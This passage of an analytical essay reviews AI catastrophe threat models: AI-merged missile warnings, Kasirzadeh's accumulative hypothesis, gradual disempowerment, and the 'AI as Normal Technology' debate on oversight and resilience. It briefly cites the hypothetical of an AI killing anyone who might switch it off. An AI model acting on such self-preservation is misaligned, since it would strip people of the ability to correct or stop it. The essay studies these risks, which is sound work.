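The danger is that an agency might use AI to combine the separate sources into a single judgement. In 1980 an officer could see that two channels disagreed. If software had merged them into a single report of a "92% probability of attack", he would not have seen the disagreement and would have had to trust that the program had weighed it correctly. Consulting a second model would help less than a second sensor does, because models tend to make the same mistakes and both would be working from the same data.

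Governments can protect the old safeguard by keeping at least one sensor feed that reaches the officers without passing through the AI. They can also give leaders more time. If a country's weapons can survive a first strike, as missiles on submarines at sea probably can, its leader can wait to see whether anything explodes, which makes a false alarm much less dangerous. Critics of the American land-based missiles have long wanted to take them off high alert for this reason. Defenders of high alert answer that missiles that can't launch quickly might tempt an enemy to destroy them first.

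Researchers could also test the danger directly by replaying the alarm of 3 June 1980 to trained officers. Half of the officers would see the original separate displays, and the other half would see an AI summary of the same data. The researchers would record how many in each group realise that the warning is false and how long they take.

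## The accumulative hypothesis: small failures ending in collapse

A false missile warning could start a catastrophe within minutes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause one over many years, even if no single failure looks like a threat to humanity. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, under which a very powerful AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. The usual example is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone who might switch it off.

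Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as a supporter of the decisive view. He wrote in 2020 that such a catastrophe has to be a single event, "the decisive moment of human history", and not a series of bad ones. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also includes a moment after which recovery is impossible, but she thinks a long decline could lead up to it and the final trigger could be small. On the decisive view, regulators should mainly watch whoever is building the most powerful systems, while on hers they also need bodies in each sector that track ordinary failures and share what they find.

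### How a small failure could grow

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe four stages. First, a disturbance such as a software bug or corrupted training data affects one part of the system. The disturbance then spreads to connected parts, as when the failure of one power station overloads others. Next it grows, perhaps because one program's mistake becomes another program's input. Finally, the system may reach a threshold at which a small push changes it suddenly and completely.

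A standard piece of arithmetic, which she doesn't use herself, shows why the last stage might come as a surprise. Suppose each failure causes k further failures on average. As long as k is below 1, one initial failure leads to this many failures in total:

1 / (1−k)

That makes two failures if k is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and a hundred if it is 0.99. Once k passes 1, a single failure can spread through much of the network. Officials who watched incidents grow from two failures to ten might think the problem was growing manageably, even though another rise in k of similar size would push it past 1. The formula only describes how far failures spread, not whether people can repair the damage afterwards.

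Kasirzadeh applies the four stages to the economy, politics and the military, which she treats as closely connected. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. She argues that as such effects build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so the next disruption is more likely to make things worse.

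### The "perfect storm" of 2040

To show how this could end in disaster, Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040 in a scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for five groups of problems:

| Problem | What has happened by 2040 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Personalised propaganda and faked recordings have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible | Deliberate misuse |
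| Insecurity | Criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell which messages are real | Deliberate misuse |
| Surveillance and lost Trust | Democracies monitor their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves | Government policy |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs, and trading programs amplify swings in the markets | Mostly systems that work as intended |
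| Rights infringement | Privacy has largely gone, and software singles people out unfairly | Policy, with some error |

The third column is a rough judgement that Kasirzadeh doesn't make, since she is writing about AI's social harms in general.

A cyberattack that uses AI then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. In these conditions, AI systems that had made only minor errors begin to fail more seriously, which affects hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

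Kasirzadeh describes the attack as "orchestrated", so the trigger is misuse rather than error. Errors help weaken society beforehand and worsen the aftermath, but they don't cause the collapse. Much of the scenario's severity also comes from the wars, because a large war is much harder to recover from than a blackout.

### Counting only errors

If we remove everything in the scenario that somebody intended and every system that works as designed, only unstable trading, some unfair profiling and the failures after the blackout remain. That is too little to support a story about the end of civilisation. The general mechanism is less affected, because nothing in the four stages requires intent, and Kasirzadeh's own examples of a first disturbance, such as a bug or a misspecified model, are errors.

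Other writers have described how errors alone might spread. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical welfare system in which AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, work for both public authorities and citizens. An early misclassification could pass from one agent to another and become very hard to contest. For instance, a housing agency's software might wrongly mark a tenant as unreliable. Because of that mark, the benefits office's software requires extra documents from her. She sends them late, and her rating falls again. By the time she appeals, several records list her as unreliable, although they all derive from one mistake. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar danger in food production, where a failure could spread quickly if farms relied on AI for irrigation, pest control and deliveries.

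The trigger could also be an error instead of the cyberattack. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room and the operators didn't realise that lines were failing. Most had power again within about two days. The CrowdStrike outage was also accidental, spread much further, and ended almost as quickly for most organisations. Both are good examples of the first three stages, but neither brought society near the kind of threshold Kasirzadeh fears.

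The most plausible errors-only version therefore involves an outside trigger. Years of wrongful debts, detentions and refusals weaken a state, which then collapses in an epidemic or war it would otherwise have survived. Kasirzadeh allows for this, saying that external events could put further stress on a weakened society. This version is coherent, but supporting it would require evidence that errors weaken states faster than states recover from them. The wrongful-debt scandals in Australia and the Netherlands are the obvious cases to study, but nobody has measured how much lasting damage they did.

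### Two objections and her replies

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected than today's. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life around the world, so a modern collapse could be global, unlike past ones.

This is a good reply about spread, but it doesn't answer the point about recovery. COVID-19 suggests the opposite of what her argument needs. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, above Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a clear global catastrophe. Yet the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic, and the same connections that carried the virus helped scientists develop vaccines within a year. A worldwide collapse would leave no unharmed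 region to send help, but that alone wouldn't make it permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks researchers to distinguish observed mechanisms from justified extrapolations and from speculation. By that standard, people have observed failures spreading between connected systems. The claim that repeated errors weaken institutions is a justified extrapolation, and the claim that this weakening would be permanent is still speculation.

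The second objection Kasirzadeh considers is that the hypothesis is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI interacts with society, and that it is a reason to monitor for early warning signs. She considers the paperclip story simpler but less realistic.

Kasirzadeh draws the path to accumulative catastrophe as a jagged line, with temporary recoveries on a worsening trend. This is realistic, but an explanation also has to rule out some outcomes, and the line fits both a scandal that damages trust and a later recovery of trust. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted, for example, that governments which had suffered several AI failures would take longer to correct the next one. Researchers could check that against records of complaints and court cases. The monitoring she proposes might produce the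 necessary data, but the proposal is not itself a test of the hypothesis.

She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This is a modest claim, because the decisive hypothesis is also very uncertain. The philosopher Adam Bales, who describes his work on a related threat as complementary to hers, treats risk modelling as a search for failures plausible enough to investigate, whether or not they are inevitable. The accumulative hypothesis meets that standard, but that doesn't mean it is likely to come true.

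### Attempts to model the threshold

Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much disruption would be too much. In a footnote she lists ways to set a critical threshold, including expert consensus and historical trends, and leaves its value to other research. She also calls for computer simulations using system dynamics, a method that represents society as quantities that raise and lower one another over time. No one seems to have simulated the whole hypothesis yet, but several papers model parts of it.

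*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses her term for one of the scenarios it models, in which the chance of extinction in any short period rises gradually as AI makes the economy grow. In one version, the risk increases in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady percentage growth in consumption raises the yearly risk by the same amount every year. To use invented numbers, a constant risk of 0.01% a year adds up to about 1% over a century, while a risk that starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points each year adds up to about 40%.

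This shows how much a slowly rising risk could matter, but the rise is assumed in the model rather than derived from particular failures. *The Economics of p(doom)* also discusses an earlier result in which people notice the growing danger and spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents them from doing so.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives a threshold from its model rather than assuming one. In the model, adaptive capacity, roughly the ability to cope when circumstances change, declines when AI help replaces exploration. With moderate use of AI, capacity can settle at a high level or at zero, with a tipping point between them. Suppose the high level is 80 on a scale of 100 and the tipping point is 30. Capacity recovers from a shock that cuts it to 35, but a shock that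 cuts it to 25 starts a decline to zero. Above a critical level of AI use, the high level can't be sustained. Performance can look fine while capacity falls, because the loss matters only when conditions change.

This is probably the closest match to what Kasirzadeh describes, and it could happen in a real agency. Caseworkers who always follow a recommendation may do well until the software fails, then find that nobody remembers how to assess a claim. However, the model doesn't represent society as a whole, and a zero in its equations is far from evidence that a real country couldn't retrain its staff.

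A third paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), finds a threshold that governs how failures spread from one AI agent to others that depend on it. It also finds that adding agents built on the same model can't reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level, which fits the earlier evidence on correlated errors.

### Losing influence to systems that work

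AI could also weaken people's control over society even if it makes no mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People exert control visibly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That dependence has given rulers a reason to educate their citizens and often to extend political rights to them.

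The American economy still depends heavily on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and roughly 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, wages would no longer be people's main source of money and influence. A government that raised most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have much less need to keep its citizens content.

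Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. The companies that gained would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards don't fall.

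The displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if AI made no errors. Imagine benefits software that always reaches the correct decision. A minister would have good reason to dismiss the caseworkers and, since appeals no longer succeed, to cut the tribunal too. After twenty years, claimants would still receive the right amount, but perhaps hardly anyone outside the software company would understand how the system worked or be able to change it. A scandal like Robodebt would slow this displacement by making ministers cautious. Reducing errors is the natural way to prevent the accumulation that Kasirzadeh describes, but it could speed up displacement.

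People sometimes treat the two ideas as one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in almost the same terms as Kasirzadeh, then illustrates it with a flowchart, based on gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs. It classifies the risk as "unintentional", which is accurate but doesn't mean a machine made an error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists five accumulative risks: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, locked-in values and "enfeeblement". All five could result from AI that does what its owners want.

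The argument relies on AI replacing people in nearly every important role, which has not happened. Formal work on it has only begun. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central feedback loop mathematically, but only for one person who comes to rely on an AI adviser. An economy or a state contains many people and organisations that can share what they notice and object.

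### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop reinforces the danger and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse course. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

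The charge is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's jagged line allows for temporary recoveries, and she says that the capacity for self-correction declines over time. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state would undermine attempts to do so. But Jedlička is right that neither paper shows why attempts at correction should fail. Investigating a failure can leave an institution safer than it was before. Opposition eventually prevailed in both the Australian and Dutch scandals, and NORAD changed its equipment after the false alarms of 1980.

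Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't do the same for all disasters. He expects resistance to bring conflict of its own, and suggests that fear of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval before such an AI exists.

### Noticing a danger that builds up slowly

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The model sets out four ways humanity might survive AI, any one of which would be enough. Technical limits could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or people could ban dangerous research. If neither happens, powerful AI might share human goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that don't.

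Vredenburgh objects that technical limits would not remove an accumulative risk, because even relatively weak AI systems could make institutions fragile if enough institutions relied on them. She compares this to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks held less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The system therefore seemed robust until it reached a tipping point, and there were few failures to persuade governments to act. Relying on a serious AI accident to prompt a ban in time is therefore risky, because the first one may come too late.

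She recommends something like the stress tests central banks now use to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A welfare agency could run a practical version by switching off its model for a week to see whether staff can still process claims.

In their published response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that their model already covers slow risks because it has a long time horizon. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, then by their definition technical limits had never made humanity safe. This keeps the model consistent, but it also means that people who thought they were safe might not find out they were wrong for a very long time.

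They also point out that the speed of a catastrophe is separate from its form. AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once. A false missile warning is hard to classify for a similar reason. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as her example of a decisive risk, because a few people control the weapons and could start a war deliberately. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the gradual build-up of nuclear arsenals. An accidental war would be abrupt but would need neither a superintelligence nor years of decline, so evidence against both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses would do little to rule it out.

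The two sides also disagree about the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that nobody should choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that what the principle permits depends on what counts as a single choice. One more agency adopting one more system adds almost no risk, so the principle permits it. But it might forbid a thousand such decisions considered together.

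Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is a real political problem, but think an ideal decision-maker could solve it. She would recognise that each year of adoption makes AI harder to withdraw later, and count that as part of this year's risk. At some point the total would become too high and she would impose a ban. This works in principle, but only if she knows roughly where the limit is, and nobody does. Vredenburgh had already warned that the limit is probably vague.

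### Making other disasters worse

A more modest claim is that AI could raise existential risk without causing a collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily causing it. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might lead governments to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

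Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could worsen older dangers. An AI arms race could worsen relations between nuclear states and draw money and attention away from other threats. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods could make people refuse vaccines in a pandemic or oppose action on climate change. Polarised politicians may also find it harder to pass laws against any danger. They think AI has little effect on the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids, beyond this general weakening of governments.

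Most of these routes involve rivalry and misinformation rather than mistaken public decisions. But the paper also argues that a good response to a pandemic depends on public trust in the authorities, and a state that has sent out thousands of false debt notices may be trusted less. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a terrible epidemic this century, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an epidemic would lead to permanent collapse. The overall chance is then 2 in 10,000. If years of official errors weakened the response enough to raise the chance of collapse in an epidemic by half, the overall chance would be 3 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how errors could add to existential risk without being able to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

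AI could also lower the risk. If it helped health officials detect outbreaks early and so halved the chance of the epidemic, the overall figure in the example would fall to 1.5 in 10,000, lower than before the errors began. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave AI's benefits mostly out of their paper and don't try to estimate AI's net effect.

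## The case for bounded harm: "AI as Normal Technology"

Some writers expect AI to do serious but limited damage, because people will adopt it slowly enough to correct their mistakes. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society.

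The word "normal" has caused confusion. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, replies that it is the wrong word for a view that expects so much change.

"AI as Normal Technology" covers AI in general and says little about false debts or wrongful detention. But it makes four claims that, if true, mean most AI errors in the public sector would not grow into a catastrophe: organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, they learn from failures, people stay in control, and governments can prepare society to absorb shocks.

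### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Inventing a method, building a product and getting people to use it all take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the last step is the slowest when lives or livelihoods are at stake. Their evidence includes about 50 ways organisations predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods that weight a small set of facts, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

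"AI as Normal Technology" attributes much of the delay in adopting AI to safety concerns. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already recognized. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

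Adopting AI cautiously limits the number of people an error can affect. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, its new software gets 2% of them wrong, and nobody notices for six months. If the agency uses the software on every case, it wrongs 10,000 people. If it is still testing the software on 1% of cases, it wrongs 100.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. American federal agencies roughly doubled the number of AI uses in their inventory in a year, but the inventory doesn't show how much they rely on those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. That figure is now old, and no government has published a comparable one for high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of hasty adoption, including a New York City chatbot that told businesses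 to break the law.

Individuals can also start using AI before their institutions adopt it. A court may take years to approve an AI system while its clerks use ChatGPT on their own, as many in Colombia's judiciary already do. Slow adoption of modern AI also does not prevent harm from older software, which was enough to produce Robodebt.

The claim is weakest for armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude because military AI involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Project Maven was supporting almost all American strikes in Iran about nine years after its founding, which is quick compared with the spread of electricity. The American military adopted language models faster still, and was using Claude within Maven less than three years after Anthropic first released it in March 2023.

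Critics have concentrated on this part of the essay. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, disputes six claims, the first of which is slow adoption. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the assumption that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. It points out that the American military already uses AI widely and that the Pentagon asked for access to Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The post also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology they are adopting.

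In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades, though he called existential threats a valid thing to worry about. He may be right about civilian government, but the Iran war makes it hard to be as confident about armies.

### Do governments learn from failure as companies do?

In May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% within minutes and then mostly recovered. Automated trading seems to have played a part, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars. Uber had a lax safety culture and sold its self-driving unit, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and the more cautious Waymo took the lead. They conclude that careless companies often lose out in the market, and that regulation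 should cover the cases where they don't.

A welfare agency faces much less of this pressure because claimants, unlike taxi passengers, can't switch to a competitor. The agency may even appear to save money through its mistakes until a court intervenes. Judges, journalists and voters have to apply the pressure that customers apply elsewhere, and in Australia and the Netherlands they took years to do it.

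Narayanan and Kapoor explain why people learn more from some failures than from others. After a road accident, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. A false debt is more like the road accident, because the victim gets a letter stating an amount she can challenge. Needless detention is closer to the social media case, because the mistake usually stays hidden. Governments are therefore more likely to learn from false debts than from needless detention.

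### Control without approving every decision

Having a person approve every decision is the safeguard governments most often promise, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a weak one. Checking every decision removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving decisions without checking them or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as regular audits, alarms for unusual behaviour, limits on what a program can access, and actions that people can reverse.

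An agency could have used several of these controls against a scheme like Robodebt. It could have programmed its software to stop issuing debts once tribunals had set aside more than, say, 5% of those appealed, or let it propose debts but not collect them. These controls need a safe state to return to, which in a welfare office usually means continuing to pay while somebody checks. A missile strike can't be undone, so in war the safeguards have to work before anybody fires.

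At Minab, several reviewers relied on the same outdated entry, which supports the doubts about human approval in "AI as Normal Technology". The case also shows that a powerful organisation may keep human approvals but neglect better controls, such as automatic checks against public maps.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control partly because they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't quite refute the prediction. But if AI became clearly better, officials would find it harder to know when to overrule its judgement of another country's intentions.

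Narayanan has since written, in a comment on a chart of how much research work AI does at Anthropic, that people needn't be involved in every task, provided they can intervene at enough points in the overall process. He would worry about AI that built its own successors in a closed loop, because it could leave people too few points at which to intervene. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the thresholds of computing power and harm on which California's SB 53 relies.

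### Resilience, and who will pay for it

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They want governments to protect the free press and whistleblowers, hire more technical experts, and require reports of serious failures. These measures would help with public-sector errors of every kind, including those that don't involve AI. In both welfare scandals, officials ignored warnings from government lawyers, and stronger whistleblower protection might have encouraged somebody to go public sooner.

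Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few approved companies. If many products depend on one model, they argue, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. The research on correlated errors suggests that an accidental fault in the model could likewise affect them all. People who fear an uncontrollable AI reply that spreading powerful models widely would make it impossible to contain a dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the two approaches conflict and that a compromise is unlikely to work.

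Governments may not invest in resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan said of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor sounded less confident in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

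Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such measures would be costly and delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They concede that organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't slow attackers, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that governments' work on resilience has been "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even where both camps agree, as on transparency and auditing, and they blame a policy process full of vetoes and procedures.

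This concession weakens the case for bounded harm more than the critics' objections do. If resilience is what keeps errors from spreading, and governments are neglecting it, then they have not yet built what would limit the harm.

### "Unlikely to be existential"

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about harms such as entrenched discrimination, lost jobs, falling trust, a weaker press and the decline of democracy. They say this emphasis roughly matches Kasirzadeh's idea that many smaller disruptions could accumulate. But her account relies largely on attackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They think such risks are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious.

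"AI as Normal Technology" states this conclusion in a single sentence, so the support for it has to come from the rest of the essay. The Industrial Revolution provides some support. It brought terrible working conditions and political upheaval, but industrial societies eventually recovered and passed laws to protect workers. Slow change would give people time to respond in the same way.

But several of the harms on their list, such as a weaker press, would damage the means of recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that democracies have declined and recovered before. Nobody has shown that AI would make such a decline permanent. Their judgement therefore seems more likely to be right than wrong, but they haven't demonstrated it.

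"AI as Normal Technology" barely addresses accidental nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later ruled the impact out. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of AI catastrophically defying its users speculative, but not the risk of nuclear war, because no measurement could settle in advance whether one will happen.

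*AI is not normal technology* objects that the danger from AI also depends on billions of future choices, which makes it more like war than like an asteroid. This dispute matters less for errors, because a war that began when software misread a warning would be a nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves class as a non-speculative risk. They exclude military AI, so they give no reason to think that this harm is bounded.

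### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Another objection to the existential label is that it draws attention away from harms already happening. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* that people should focus on AI's real harms, such as wrongful arrests, instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

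The first part of the argument is that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so whatever is devoted to extinction risk can't go to people in debt or in jail. The second is that talk of extinction suits technology companies, because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and moves the debate away from what those products do now. O'Sullivan (2025) makes the second point in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accusing technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

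A House of Lords committee took a milder position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, but didn't rule out a catastrophe. The paper adds that rich countries' interest in future suffering can leave them ignorant of suffering in poorer ones.

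Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's case, the distraction argument doesn't require the catastrophic risk to be small. Talking about the risk could draw help away from people in need even if the risk is real, so evidence of distraction wouldn't show that the risk is imaginary.

California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk in a way that leaves out most wrongful debts and detentions. But there is no sign that legislators would have written a law about welfare errors if they hadn't been thinking about weapons, so SB 53 is not a clear example of one concern displacing the other.

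### What Hoes and Gilardi found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read only about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks, and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

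If existential stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The differences were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Statistically clear after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
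| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will look positive by chance. Only one of the seven differences points towards distraction, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, but in every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely.

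The result is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, foundations and newspaper editors, who have to divide a fixed budget or limited hours, whereas participants could rate both dangers highly without giving anything up. Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing about extinction for years. And the immediate risks were broad ones such as bias and misinformation, so the result doesn't show whether the headlines changed concern about a wrongful debt or a bombed school.

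Some readers have overstated what the study shows. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, by a writer worried about extinction, says the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A better test of the distraction claim would track grants, parliamentary hours and news coverage over several years.

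Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. If they are right, even people who care mainly about extinction may do better to talk about harms that voters can already see.

### Which harms should come first?

The argument for helping present victims doesn't depend on the scale of the harm. If the state bills a woman for a debt she doesn't owe, it has wronged her and owes her a refund and an apology, whatever other dangers exist. A court wouldn't dismiss a theft case because murder is worse. Present errors also have known victims and often a known remedy, so officials can tell whether their efforts are working.

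Accepting that the harm is bounded doesn't justify ignoring it. In a Jotwell review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a legal scholar notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms AI does now.

An existential catastrophe, by contrast, would be permanent, because it would leave nobody able to repair the damage. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the loss is large enough to outweigh its low probability when the two are multiplied. About 8 billion people are alive, so a safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. Few reforms of a benefits office could match that. A reduction of one in a billion would save eight lives on average. Counting 1,000 future people for everyone alive today would bring that back to 8,000.

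Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude because there are no comparable past events to count and no precise model to work from. In the example, nobody could say whether the safeguard saves eight people or 8,000. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

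*Big bang, low bar*, a paper answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of "AI doomsday", takes its title from the principle that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Applying this principle doesn't require precise estimates. It seems right as a guide to attention and research, but it is less persuasive as a reason for strict laws, whose burdens are certain and immediate.

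If the harm from these errors is bounded, governments should rank them by how many people they hurt, how badly, and how much it would cost to prevent them. Most of the money would go to appeals, audits and faster compensation, and much of it would address errors made by simple software. Military targeting errors would rank high because they kill people.

If permanence deserves special weight, accidental nuclear war is the greatest concern, followed by errors that damage a society's ability to correct its mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency falsely bills 100,000 people, but a working tribunal cancels the debts within a year. In another country, a faulty model leads courts to dismiss 1,000 valid complaints against the government, and nobody finds out for a decade. On this view, the dismissed complaints would be the greater worry, even though the false bills hurt more people.

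Both rankings support much of the same practical work. An independent court, for example, helps both the woman with the false debt and a society that might go wrong. But their top priorities require the same skilled people, so a government with one team of AI auditors would have to decide whether to send it first to the benefits office or the missile-warning centre.
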